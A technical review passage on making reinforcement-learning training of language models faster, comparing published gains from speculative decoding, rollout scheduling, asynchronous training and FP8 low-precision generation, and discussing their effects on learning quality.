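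The same data are a reason for caution about the simulations behind Nvidia's projected 2.5× end-to-end speedup. For Qwen3-8B with five-token drafts and an acceptance length of 4, the simulator gives a generation speedup of about 3×. In the real base-model run, five-token drafts had a slightly better acceptance length, but the speedup was only 1.44×. Some gap is expected because the simulation assumes 8-bit precision and leaves out the overheads of current software, but a factor of two is large.

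Speculative decoding sped up the reasoning model's training end to end by a factor of 1.35 in synchronous training, but only 1.24 in the asynchronous test described earlier, which had a policy lag of one update. The asynchronous gain was smaller because much of the generation already overlapped with the learner's work.

Other groups may find it hard to match these results without a suitable drafter. Kim and colleagues ran Nvidia's software on the same problems with ready-made drafters and got acceptance lengths of only 1.2–2.4. In their own system, EAGLE-3 drafters trained on general data shortened the training step by 0.4% and 3.3% for two Qwen models but lengthened it by 26% for Llama 3.1-8B.

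The Llama drafter worked well at the start of a rollout and badly later on. Early in training, its acceptance length was 2.29 over the first 512 tokens but only 1.2–1.3 beyond the first thousand. Based on the team's timings, drafting saved time only when the acceptance length was above about 1.6. The drafter therefore slowed down the long rollouts, which everything else had to wait for.

### Drafting from earlier text

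An *n-gram* drafter uses no neural network. It searches existing text for the last few tokens of the rollout and proposes whatever followed them before. It needs no training and little or no GPU memory, but published results conflict. The table converts them into generation speedups over ordinary decoding. It includes two systems that search earlier rollouts of the same problem. *Beat the Long Tail* (Shao, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) describes one, called DAS, and *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the other with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

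| Source | Text that the drafter searches | Generation speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues | Plain n-gram drafting | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | Plain n-gram drafting | 0.96–1.09 |
| Chang and colleagues | Earlier outputs, with a method designed for serving (SuffixDecoding) | 0.71–1.71 |
| Chang and colleagues | Earlier rollouts of the same problem (SRT) | 1.40–2.07 |
| Shao and colleagues | Recent rollouts of the same problem (DAS) | About 2 in math, 1.3 in code |
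| Kim and colleagues | The opening of an earlier rollout (Spec-RL) | 0.95–0.98 |

NgramRL isn't in the table because Pandey and colleagues don't compare its speed with that of ordinary decoding. They report 3.6 to 7.8 tokens per pass for NgramRL late in training, compared with 2.3 to 4.2 for SuffixDecoding. But they use drafts of 16 tokens, and Nvidia's results show that tokens per pass can be misleading when drafts are long. The 1.38× speedup they report is relative to a slower version of NgramRL, in which the GPU waited for the CPU during about 29% of each cycle.

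Drafter design explains much of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues tested three designs on the same model and tasks. Plain n-gram drafting changed generation speed little, while searching earlier rollouts of the same problem made generation up to twice as fast. In NgramRL, using one shared record instead of a separate one for each problem lowered the output from 3.05 to 2.41 tokens per pass. Nvidia's negative result is therefore evidence against plain n-gram drafting, but it is little evidence about drafting from earlier rollouts of the same problem.

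Kim and colleagues' negative result is for Spec-RL, which makes only limited use of earlier rollouts. It takes an earlier rollout from the beginning and keeps the text up to the first rejection, whereas DAS and SRT can find a new match at any later point. Spec-RL reused only 4–7% of the tokens for the two Qwen models. It reused half for Llama, but checking the old tokens took so long that generation still became slower. Spec-RL also relaxes the acceptance rule to keep more text, so its rollouts don't follow the policy's distribution exactly.

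The workload matters as well. In their math test of DAS, Shao and colleagues used only 1,209 problems, with 16 answers to each, and a sampling temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and lowering it raises the probability of the most likely tokens. When a drafter proposes a single token with certainty ($q = 1$), the chance of acceptance equals the policy's own probability for that token. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which they call common in post-training, and n-gram drafting helped little with their slowest rollouts. Still, SRT gained 1.40× on the problem set that Nvidia used, so such problems don't rule out a gain, at least for a small model.

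Batch size only partly explains how much speculative decoding helps. DAS gained more in its math run, which began with 256 rollouts per GPU, than in its code run, which began with 16. It avoids much of the overhead that speculation adds in large batches by predicting which rollouts will be long, giving those longer drafts and turning speculation off for short ones. This worked up to 15% better than unlimited drafting.

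Reusing earlier rollouts probably speeds up training when a small model sees a limited set of problems repeatedly. Runs that see each problem once or twice should gain less, since they have little history to search. A group that compares several rewards or seeds on the same problems could, in principle, give each run the previous run's rollouts to search from the start. The acceptance rule would still keep the model's output distribution unchanged. None of these papers tests this idea, though it would suit the kind of experiment counted in experiment capacity.

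### Large batches and the long tail

SpecActor reduces the overhead of speculation on the large batches at the start of a step, while EfficientRollout delays speculation until the batch has shrunk.

Usually, the drafter waits while the policy checks its tokens, and the policy waits while the drafter works. SpecActor puts them on separate GPUs and lets the drafter continue before the policy has finished checking its last tokens. If a token is rejected, the drafts after it are useless, so a limit keeps the drafter from running too far ahead. The policy's GPUs spend more of their time checking, which takes the most computation.

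Late in the step, SpecActor uses the GPUs that have become idle. Different drafters suit different rollouts, and no one knows beforehand which will be fastest. The system therefore gives a slow rollout several drafters at once, each with its own copy of the policy to check the tokens, and keeps the copy that finishes first. (This is safe only if all copies make the same random choices. With independent choices, the first to finish would tend to be a shorter answer, and the policy would learn from a biased sample.)

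On 256 GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues measured rollouts 2.0–2.4 times as fast with their form of speculative decoding as with ordinary decoding, and training steps 1.5–1.7 times as fast. In a test of one step, ordinary speculative decoding reduced rollout time by only 2.6%. Separating the drafter from the policy then sped up rollouts by a factor of 1.3, adjusting the drafts for each rollout by a further 1.2, and racing several drafters by another 1.2.

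EfficientRollout uses a compressed copy of the policy as its drafter, storing most of the weights in 4 bits instead of 16. It makes a new copy in 1.3–2.6 seconds at every training step, so the drafter is never out of date. The copy also shares the policy's KV cache.

This drafter is accurate but slow. The engine accepted 95–98% of its tokens, compared with 54–60% for the EAGLE-3 drafters in the same tests. But drafting a token takes at least 36% as long as an ordinary pass, by the team's idealized estimate, whereas EAGLE-3 needed 5–8%. Acceptance improved during training because RL concentrated the policy's probability on fewer tokens, so small errors in the copy mattered less.

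The system uses the batch size and text length to predict when speculation will speed up generation, and keeps it off until then. Speculation stayed off for only the first 6–11% of decoding steps, but those steps affect overall speed. For Qwen2.5-14B, using the same kind of drafter from the start made generation 4% slower than ordinary decoding, while the full system made it 21% faster.

| Model | Generation, ordinary | Generation, EfficientRollout | Whole step, ordinary | Whole step, EfficientRollout | End-to-end speedup |
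|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4 s | 62.4 s | 132.6 s | 111.9 s | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 126.6 s | 104.9 s | 221.1 s | 197.7 s | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 126.4 s | 112.2 s | 186.9 s | 173.3 s | 1.08 |

These runs limited rollouts to about 8,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues report that step time fell by up to 34%, a speedup of about 1.5 times, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and a temperature of 0.6. They also repeated the Qwen2.5-7B comparison with three seeds. Final accuracy averaged 73.3% with EfficientRollout and 73.2% without it, which is better evidence that learning is unchanged than a single pair of curves.

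### Which gains raise experiment capacity?

All these end-to-end comparisons keep the number of GPUs fixed, so a shorter step means fewer GPU-hours per run. If runs consisted only of training steps, a cluster that completes 24 runs a month would complete about 26–28 with EfficientRollout's speedups, 32–33 with Nvidia's synchronous ones and 36–40 with SpecActor's. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different models and baselines.

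The reductions in run time in the table apply to a cluster that would otherwise have left the same GPUs idle. Much of the benefit of speculative decoding comes from the long tail, when only a few long responses are still being generated and GPU capacity would otherwise be wasted. A group can also recover some of that capacity by packing each run onto fewer GPUs or by overlapping generation with learning, so the gains don't simply multiply, as in Nvidia's asynchronous result. If a group already packs its runs tightly, EfficientRollout should shorten each run by less than the table indicates, because the group's batches stay large for longer.

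Racing several drafters is the clearest example of a latency gain. It uses several GPUs for one rollout, which makes sense if those GPUs are reserved and idle but not if another experiment could use them. Methods that save time while the batch is still large are better candidates for raising capacity on a busy cluster. SpecActor's separation of drafter and policy is one such method, and accurate short drafts may be another if checking them takes little compute.

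Nvidia's step times exclude the initial training of the EAGLE-3 drafter, which also uses GPU time. If that training took 480 GPU-hours, as much as one ordinary run in the earlier example, the savings would exceed it during the fourth run from the same starting model, because a speedup of 1.41 saves about 140 GPU-hours per run. Training a drafter would therefore save compute overall in a comparison of 12 runs on one model, but not in a study that tries a dozen different models once each. Drafters built from earlier rollouts or from a compressed copy of the policy avoid this initial training.

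## What do batching, scheduling and asynchronous execution contribute?

Speculative decoding shortens the wait for the slowest rollouts, while better scheduling gives the other GPUs useful work during that wait. Published gains from scheduling range from 8% to more than fourfold. The largest come from comparisons with simple systems that leave GPUs idle for much of each step. One recent design gained 31–44% over a system that already adapts to its workload. Several of these methods also change what the policy learns from, because they drop some long answers or train on old ones.

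### One long rollout

Suppose eight GPUs generate 64 rollouts, eight on each, and every rollout grows by 100 tokens a second. Sixty-three rollouts are 2,000 tokens long and one is 10,000. Seven GPUs finish after 20 seconds, but the eighth needs 100. If the learner waits for the whole batch, the step takes 800 GPU-seconds, but the GPUs work for only 240 of them and are idle 70% of the time. The eighth GPU is also inefficient for the last 80 seconds, because it reads all of the model's weights at every pass to advance a single rollout.

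The long rollout contains only 7% of the batch's tokens. If the GPUs could split all the tokens evenly and keep their initial speed, they would finish the batch in about 21 seconds.

Real batches can be more uneven than this. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. Three quarters of the responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit. Agent rollouts are uneven too. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the longest 10% of rollouts on software engineering tasks accounted for more than half of the total rollout time.

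### Continuous batching

Modern serving engines already avoid one kind of waiting by using *continuous batching*. They can change the group of sequences they are processing after every decoding pass, so a waiting sequence immediately replaces a finished one. With static batching, an engine starts a fixed group and admits no other sequences until the longest has finished.

Suppose the step in the example has 640 rollouts, only one of them long, and memory limits each GPU to eight at a time. Continuous batching keeps every GPU full for the first 200 seconds. But if the long rollout starts at 180 seconds, it runs until 280, and seven GPUs are idle for the last 80 seconds, or 25% of the GPU time in the step. Starting the long rollout first would avoid the problem, but the engine can't identify it in advance.

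Continuous batching helps only while other sequences are waiting. Near the end of a synchronous step none are left, and the engine can't start the next step's rollouts because the learner hasn't yet produced the weights that should generate them. The remedies below either rearrange the work while still generating each step's rollouts with the latest weights, or relax that requirement.

### Putting long rollouts in separate steps

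RollPacker, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, collects the prompts that lead to long answers and runs them together. Each training step needs 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. In a *short round*, the system starts 160 prompts with ten rollouts each, a quarter more of both. It accepts a prompt once eight of its rollouts are complete and ends the round once it has accepted 128 prompts. The other 32 prompts go into a queue. After four short rounds the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs them in one *long round* without extra rollouts.

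Of the 1,600 rollouts in a short round, 576 never reach the learner. Generating them takes little extra time because decoding is memory-bound, but their KV caches take up memory. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the engines ran low on cache space so often that a short round took 87% of the time of a long one. Splitting each copy of the model across two GPUs freed some memory and cut the time for short rounds by 25%.

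The table gives end-to-end speedups over veRL, a widely used framework, as Gao and colleagues added parts of their system one by one. All runs used Nvidia H800 GPUs and a mix of math, code and general questions.

| Model and response limit | GPUs | Separate long rounds only | With faster scoring | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8K tokens | 16 | 1.30 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16K tokens | 32 | 1.48 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
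| Qwen2.5-32B, 32K tokens | 64 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.56 |

In a further test with the 14-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, RollPacker reached about 2.2 times veRL's throughput. For the smallest model, most of the gain came from scoring answers faster. RollPacker scores each answer while others are still being generated, and it stops slow code tests early. About 5% of prompts had been hitting a 30-second time limit, and none of them earned a reward. RollPacker stops a test after 1.5 times the longest time a correct answer has needed, with a minimum of two seconds.

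Validation scores stayed nearly the same as veRL's over 80 training steps. Gao and colleagues argue that their method changes only the order of the training data. That is true of the prompts, but each accepted prompt in a short round loses its two slowest rollouts, so the policy trains on fewer long answers than it would normally produce. If long answers are wrong more often, dropping them also raises the group's average reward, which changes every advantage. Starting extra prompts but no extra rollouts per prompt would avoid most of this bias, but generation for the 32-billion-parameter model would then take an average of 259 seconds per step instead of 170, compared with 673 without separate long rounds. The similar scores suggest that the bias does little harm over 80 steps, but it could matter more in a longer run, especially if the task requires long reasoning.

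### Stopping and resuming rollouts

APRIL keeps unfinished rollouts instead of discarding them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it started 512 rollouts, stopped when 256 were complete, and continued the rest in the next step with the new weights. A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions, although no rollout spanned more than five versions.

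Most of the tests used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on eight AMD MI300 GPUs. Compared with the same system without resuming, APRIL raised rollout throughput by 24–44% with GRPO but only 8–11% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The DAPO gains are below the 20% minimum given in the paper's introduction for all the algorithms. DAPO already starts extra rollouts and stops once it has enough usable ones, so it probably left less idle time for APRIL to remove.

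These figures cover generation only. If generation takes 70% of a step, a 24–44% increase makes the whole step 1.16 to 1.27 times as fast.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 was mostly the same with and without APRIL, though in some runs final accuracy was up to 8% higher with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that text from several policies makes the training data more varied. But in several of the runs without APRIL, responses suddenly grew to the length limit late in training and scores fell, so part of the difference may come from unstable baselines. The results are better evidence that resuming unfinished responses does no harm than that it improves learning.

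### Generating while the learner trains

Asynchronous RL lets the engines keep generating without waiting for new weights. In the simplest version, they generate the next batch while the learner trains on the current one, so every rollout comes from weights that are one update old. A fully asynchronous system keeps the engines full. Completed groups enter a queue, the learner takes a batch whenever enough are ready, and the engines receive new weights mid-rollout.

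A lag of one update doesn't remove the long tail, because the learner still needs a complete batch. When Gao and colleagues added RollPacker to a version of veRL that already had this lag, with eight GPUs for generation and eight for training, steps became 1.71 times as fast.

Training can partly overlap with generation without any policy lag. The gradient of a batch is a sum over its rollouts, so the learner can compute the finished rollouts' part while the others are still running, and update the weights only at the end. RollPacker does this by moving half of the GPUs from generation to training partway through a long round. In one test, this cut long rounds from 124 to 115 seconds, a speedup of 8%.

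Old rollouts are less useful for learning. Suppose the policy solved a problem in two of eight attempts when the engine generated the group, but would now solve it in seven. The update would then mostly correct mistakes that the policy now rarely makes. GRPO's limit on each update also removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already moved far enough, so parts of an old rollout may contribute nothing.

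### What determines policy lag

Engineers at the company Applied Compute worked out how large the lag will be in a fully asynchronous system. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, define it as the number of updates between a rollout's first token and its use in training. When generation is the slower side, their formula is

$$\text{average lag} \approx \frac{C\,M}{B} + \rho$$

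where $C$ is the number of rollouts in progress, $B$ is the number of rollouts per update, and $\rho$ is the speed of generation divided by the speed at which the learner could process rollouts. $M$ measures how uneven the rollouts are. It is the average length of the longest rollout in a group divided by the average length of all rollouts.

The first term gives the number of updates during generation. In the time one average rollout takes, the engines complete $C$ rollouts, which is enough for $C/B$ updates. The factor $M$ accounts for waiting for the longest rollout in the group. The second term comes from the queue. While the learner works on one batch, a fraction $\rho$ of the next batch arrives, and those rollouts are one update older by the time the learner uses them.

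In one run with Qwen3-8B on math problems, 120 rollouts were in progress, each update used 240, $M$ was 1.42 and $\rho$ was 0.63. The formula gives a lag of 1.34 updates, and the measured lag was 1.26. Across six runs, the largest error was 0.27.

Average length does not appear in the formula, because longer rollouts take longer to generate but also make updates less frequent. One set of problems averaged 11,290 tokens per rollout, with an $M$ of 1.29 and a lag of 1.85 updates. Another set averaged only 6,740 tokens, but its $M$ was 1.68 and its lag was 2.37 updates.

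The lag also depends on how a fixed pool of GPUs is split. The invented example below has 16 GPUs, and a training GPU processes tokens three times as fast as a generation GPU produces them. Each generation GPU runs 16 rollouts at a time, each update uses 192 rollouts, $M$ is 1.4, and the queue holds one batch. The last two rows use the version of the formula for a learner that can't keep up.

| Generation GPUs | Learner GPUs | Speed of the run | Average lag |
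|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 83% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 100% | 2.4 |
| 13 | 3 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 14 | 2 | 50% | 1.4 |

The balanced split is the fastest and has the greatest lag. It is better to give the learner too many GPUs than too few, since the 10/6 split is faster and has less lag than the 13/3 split. Dong and colleagues recommend the same, and their runs on eight GPUs show the trade-off between speed and lag.

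Going from 12/4 to 10/6 makes each update take 20% longer, so it would raise experiment capacity only if the fresher rollouts reduced the number of updates needed by more than a sixth. The formulas can't be used to check this, because they predict lag but not its effect on learning.

Some ways of reducing lag barely slow training. When the learner was slightly too slow, shrinking the queue from two batches to one cut the measured lag from 3.09 to 2.01 updates and raised the step time only from 141 to 143 seconds. But another common method, discarding rollouts above a maximum lag, biases the training data toward short rollouts, because long ones are older when they finish.

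### Using rollouts more than once

Most systems train on each rollout once. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner reuse some rollouts when new ones are late. Reused rollouts can make up at most half of a batch, count half as much as normal in the update, and must come from the current or previous version of the weights used for generation. These precautions matter because simply reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts made a 4-billion-parameter model learn more slowly and reach a lower final performance.

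On math problems, ReFlow reached 1.19 to 2.06 times the throughput of three veRL setups, one synchronous and two asynchronous. The tests used Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 16 to 128 H800 GPUs. However, throughput was measured in tokens processed by the learner, which counts a rollout again each time it is reused. If half of each ReFlow batch were reused rollouts, 2.06 times the throughput would mean only 1.03 times as many new rollouts.

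The gain is therefore real only if repeated rollouts are nearly as useful as new ones. There is some evidence that they are, because training reward rose about as much per step as in the other systems and reached similar levels in fewer hours. But these rewards were measured on the training problems. RollPacker and APRIL have better evidence of matched quality because they were tested on separate problems.

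ReFlow also moves GPUs between generation and training during a run. This takes 6 to 9 seconds on 32 GPUs, compared with almost four minutes to restart the software. With the 8-billion-parameter model, fully asynchronous veRL left the learner idle for 56% of each step and the engines idle for less than 4%. ReFlow cut the learner's idle time to 16% of each step. Moving learner GPUs to generation would have removed some of this idle time without using any rollout twice.

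### Agents and tool calls

Google's Tunix runs other rollouts while some wait for tools, and it sends each group of rollouts to the learner as soon as the group is complete and scored. In a timeline Google published of one agentic run, the accelerator chips were busy much more of the time than the CPU threads, which were mostly waiting for environments. Google doesn't report a speedup, so the size of the gain is unknown.

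When a tool returns its result, the system has to choose a machine to continue the rollout. Suppose an agent has a history of 50,000 tokens and a tool returns 500 more. The machine that holds the agent's KV cache needs to process only the new 500, while any other machine has to process all 50,500. But if every rollout returns to its old machine, some machines may develop long queues while others are idle.

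Dynamo (NVIDIA, 2026) distributes requests among serving engines, balancing cache reuse against each machine's current load. The same approach helps with separate attempts at one task, because they often begin with identical instructions and code. It helps most when prefill takes up much of the run, as it can in agentic work, and helps little with short math prompts that have long answers.

Libra uses tool results to estimate how long a rollout will become. In one coding example, a rollout with eight tool calls and little returned text ended at about 7,400 tokens. Two others, in which calls failed repeatedly, made 46 and 50 calls and reached the 40,960-token limit. Chen and colleagues say the tool results cause the extra length. Hard tasks might also cause both the failures and the length, but tool results would still be useful for scheduling if they predict length well.

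Short and long rollouts run fastest on differently divided GPUs. With a separate copy of the model on each of eight GPUs, throughput was 1,852 tokens a second for rollouts of up to 2,000 tokens, but only 430 for those of 16,000 to 32,000. With one copy spread over all eight GPUs, throughput was 591 for the short rollouts and 1,220 for the long ones. Libra runs several such arrangements side by side. After each tool result, it looks up how many tokens followed earlier similar results, and moves the rollout to another arrangement if that is expected to save more time than the move takes. Moving the cache of a 40,000-token rollout to another machine takes about 0.7 seconds.

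On coding tasks, this scheduling by tool results raised throughput by 28%, from 568 to 730 tokens a second. On search tasks, it chose the best arrangement 91% of the time and reached 2,700 tokens a second, compared with 3,102 for a scheduler given every length in advance. Better predictions could therefore raise throughput on search tasks by at most another 15%.

Chen and colleagues tested the full Libra system with two Qwen3 models on 48 Nvidia A800 GPUs. Its throughput was 3.5 to 4.2 times that of veRL with generation and training taking turns on the same GPUs, but only 1.31 to 1.44 times that of DynaRL, which moves GPUs between the two stages. All systems reached comparable rewards. On the search tasks, DynaRL took 23.5 hours to reach the target and Libra took 16.2, so the GPU-hours per run fell from 1,128 to 778. These figures include the effect of any loss in learning per rollout, at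 least as far as the reward reflects it.

### Why the speedups don't multiply

| Source and system | Models and GPUs | Baseline | Gain | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, RollPacker | Qwen2.5, 7B–32B; 16–64 H800 | Synchronous veRL | 2.03–2.56, end to end | Validation scores matched over 80 steps |
| Zhou and colleagues, APRIL | Qwen3, 4B and 8B; 8 MI300 | Same system without resuming | 1.08–1.44, generation only | AIME 2024 accuracy mostly equal, sometimes higher |
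| Tian and colleagues, ReFlow | Qwen3, 8B–32B; 16–128 H800 | Synchronous and asynchronous veRL | 1.19–2.06, tokens used in training | Similar training reward |
| Chen and colleagues, Libra | Qwen3, 14B and 30B; 48 A800 | veRL on shared GPUs | 3.5–4.2, throughput | Comparable reward |
| Chen and colleagues, Libra | Qwen3, 14B and 30B; 48 A800 | DynaRL | 1.31–1.44, throughput | Comparable reward |

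No cluster could get the speedup of about 32 times that comes from multiplying the highest figure for each of the four systems, because the methods often remove the same idle time.

In the example with one long rollout, suppose training takes another 30 seconds, so the whole step takes 130. A method that keeps all the GPUs supplied with rollouts could reduce generation to about 21 seconds per step on average, which would shorten the step to 51 seconds, a speedup of 2.5. A second method that achieves the same speedup when used alone would then add almost nothing, because the idle time is already gone. Multiplying the two speedups would wrongly give a step of about 20 seconds, which is less than training takes on its own.

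The published comparisons show the same effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RollPacker was 2.03 times as fast as veRL but only 1.14 times as fast as a version of RLHFuse that Gao and colleagues had strengthened with two parts of their own system. They also mention research that fills idle GPUs with work from other training jobs. A group with many experiments could do this without changing any of its runs, but it would then gain less from RollPacker and probably from speculative decoding.

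Gains combine when they shorten different parts of a step. RollPacker's faster scoring added to the gain from separate long rounds because scoring had been a separate wait. The size of each gain still depends on what is already in place, so the reliable way to find a combined speedup is to add the methods to the same system one at a time and measure the speed after each addition.

The number of extra experiments a group can run therefore depends on the software it already uses. If a cluster completes 24 runs a month with synchronous veRL, RollPacker's measured speedups would raise that to 48–61. If it completes 24 with the strengthened RLHFuse, RollPacker's measured speedups over that system would raise the monthly total to 27–53.

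## What does low-precision generation contribute, and what can it break?

Low-precision inference stores and computes numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which makes generation 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast in most published tests. The effect on the whole training step ranges from a 5% slowdown to a speedup of about 1.25 times. Unlike speculative decoding, low precision also changes the probabilities the serving engine samples from, and some training runs have collapsed as a result.

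### What the engine keeps in fewer bits

Most of the systems below use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The common variant has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, and its largest value is 448. The software splits the weights into blocks and scales each block so that its largest weight becomes 448, which makes good use of the format's range. If the largest weight in a block is 0.448, the software divides every weight in that block by 0.001. A weight of 0.0305 then becomes 30.5. Rounding to the nearest FP8 value, called *quantization*, changes this to 30, so the engine computes with 0.0300.

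An engine can quantize the weights, the *activations* (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and the KV cache, which it can store in 8 bits. It rounds the weights once each time new ones arrive from the learner, but it rounds the activations during every pass because they depend on the text. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that supports all three but leaves a few sensitive parts in 16 bits, including the last layer, which produces the token probabilities.

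Decoding is mostly memory-bound, so storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 speeds it up. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an H100 reads the weights in 2.4 milliseconds instead of 4.8. Large batches also run faster because the chip can multiply matrices up to twice as fast in FP8, according to *AIS* (2026). An 8-bit KV cache takes half as long to read and lets about twice as many rollouts fit in memory.

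Measured gains from low-precision generation are well below a factor of two. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) timed generation on H100s with up to 128 rollouts at once.

| Model size | GPUs per copy of the model | Generation speedup with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1.10–1.12 |
| 14 billion | 1 | 1.26–1.29 |
| 14 billion | 2 | 1.08–1.12 |
| 32 billion | 2 | 1.29–1.33 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 1.07–1.10 |

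Spreading a model over more GPUs reduces the gain from FP8, because the GPUs then spend more of their time communicating. FP8 should therefore suit a group that puts each run on only a few GPUs, where speculative decoding helps less.

Quantizing the KV cache can speed up generation more than quantizing the weights. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s with rollouts of up to 20,000 tokens. Quantizing weights and activations made generation about 20% faster, quantizing only the cache made it 38% faster, and doing both made it 44% faster. With a 16-bit cache, the engine often ran out of cache space and had to interrupt rollouts, which wasted computation. If the two gains were independent, they would combine to 66% rather than 44%, so they must overlap, probably because smaller weights also leave more room for the cache.

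Gains were larger, at 30–50%, for a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. For a much larger MoE model, *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that FP8 cut rollout time by 30% at a length of 32,000 tokens and total training time by nearly 20%. Those figures imply that rollouts took about two thirds of training time, within the range of published shares.

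### Two versions of one policy

Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the engine, with its rounded weights, gives it 0.45. The learner's probability is about 1.11 times the engine's, which is harmless for one token. But the probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token had this same ratio, the two rollout probabilities would differ by a factor of about 38,000 after 100 tokens and more than $10^{45}$ after 1,000.

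Real errors are mostly smaller and partly cancel. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, measured them for Qwen3-8B with identical weights in the engine and the learner. The engine's log-probability for its own tokens exceeded the learner's by an average of 0.0007 per token when both used 16 bits and by 0.0068 when both used 8. Over a 1,000-token rollout, the engine's probability for the whole sequence would typically be about 2 times the learner's at 16 bits and 900 times at 8.

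This training-inference mismatch makes the data slightly off-policy even when the engine has the newest weights. Policy lag has a similar effect, but fresher rollouts don't remove a mismatch caused by rounding.

### Correcting the mismatch

The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the learner's probability divided by the engine's. In the example, the engine picks the token 45% of the time and each occurrence counts 1.11 times, so the token has the same influence as if the engine had picked it 50% of the time.

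The weights become a problem when the engine picks a token that it considers very unlikely. Li, Elangovan and colleagues (2026), in *QuRL*, found ratios of up to 100,000, enough for one token to dominate an entire update. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) therefore caps the weight:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{learner}}}{p_{\text{engine}}},\; C\right)$$

where $C$ is usually 2.

The cap introduces a bias. Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the engine gives it 0.002. The correct weight is 10, but TIS caps it at 2, so the policy learns a fifth of what it should from this token. It generally learns too little from tokens whose probability the engine sets too low. A higher cap reduces the bias but gives single tokens more influence. *InterQ-RL* (2026) lists a cap of 2 for one published method and 5 for another. Weighting tokens one at a time also ignores the mismatch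 in the text before them, so even the uncapped version is an approximation.

In the 8-billion-parameter runs by Qiu and colleagues, reward, response length and AIME 2024 accuracy all stayed close to the 16-bit run's with TIS, but accuracy was noticeably lower without it.

TIS may not be enough for long runs. Li and colleagues found that it worked well for up to 500 training steps, but training collapsed after more than 1,000, as the average difference in log-probability rose from 0.002 to 0.025. Their first remedy compensates for the cap. If TIS cuts the weight of a token in a good answer to a fifth, it raises GRPO's upper limit fivefold, from 1.2 to 6 times the old probability, so the token can keep contributing. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) also found a fixed limit inadequate with FP8 rollouts.

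An RL step usually changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighboring 8-bit values, so the rounded weight in the engine often stays the same. In the layers Zhang checked, 5.8% of the 16-bit weights had changed after seven training steps, but only 0.8% of their 8-bit versions had. The learner keeps the precise weights, so small changes add up and reach the engine eventually, but late. QuRL's second remedy is to rescale the model once before training, which makes updates larger relative to the rounding.

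Li and colleagues report that using 8-bit rollouts with a full-precision learner made generation 20–80% faster for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An 8-bit integer version averaged 55.5% on five reasoning tests, which they report as 1.7% above the baseline.

### Using 8 bits in training too

Jet-RL removes much of the mismatch by having the learner round weights and activations the same way the engine does when the learner processes a rollout. The learner still stores precise weights. Xi and colleagues compared this design with 16-bit training and with the more common combination of FP8 rollouts and a 16-bit learner. The table gives average test scores.

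| Model | Rollout limit and training problems | 16 bits throughout | FP8 rollouts only | FP8 in both (Jet-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8K, GSM8K and MATH | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8K, GSM8K and MATH | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8K, GSM8K and MATH | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16K, GSM8K and MATH | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16K, GSM8K and MATH | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
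| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16K, DeepMATH | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

Jet-RL converged every time, but it scored 1 to 3 points below 16-bit training in five of the six comparisons. Learning speed is throughput times effectiveness, so any extra steps needed to close that gap would reduce the gain.

The paper's best-known speedups come from different models. The 1.33× generation speedup is for a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.16× end-to-end speedup is for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, generation became only about 1.10 times as fast, and the learner's part of the step became 1.41 times as fast. The three Qwen3-8B figures are consistent if generation took about 76% of the original step. In that case, about half of the time saved came from the learner, and FP8 rollouts alone would have given an end-to-end speedup of roughly 1.07×.

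Zhang tested 8-bit rollouts and training on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation. These GPUs directly support MXFP8, a format in which every 32 numbers share a scale. The next table compares Zhang's results with those of the other studies that give end-to-end figures.

| Source | Workload | Where it uses 8 bits | Generation speedup | End-to-end speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Each Prompt Matters* | Very large MoE model, 32K tokens | Rollouts | 1.43 | Nearly 1.25 |
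| Xi and colleagues | 8B model, up to 8K tokens, H100 | Rollouts and training | About 1.10 | 1.16 |
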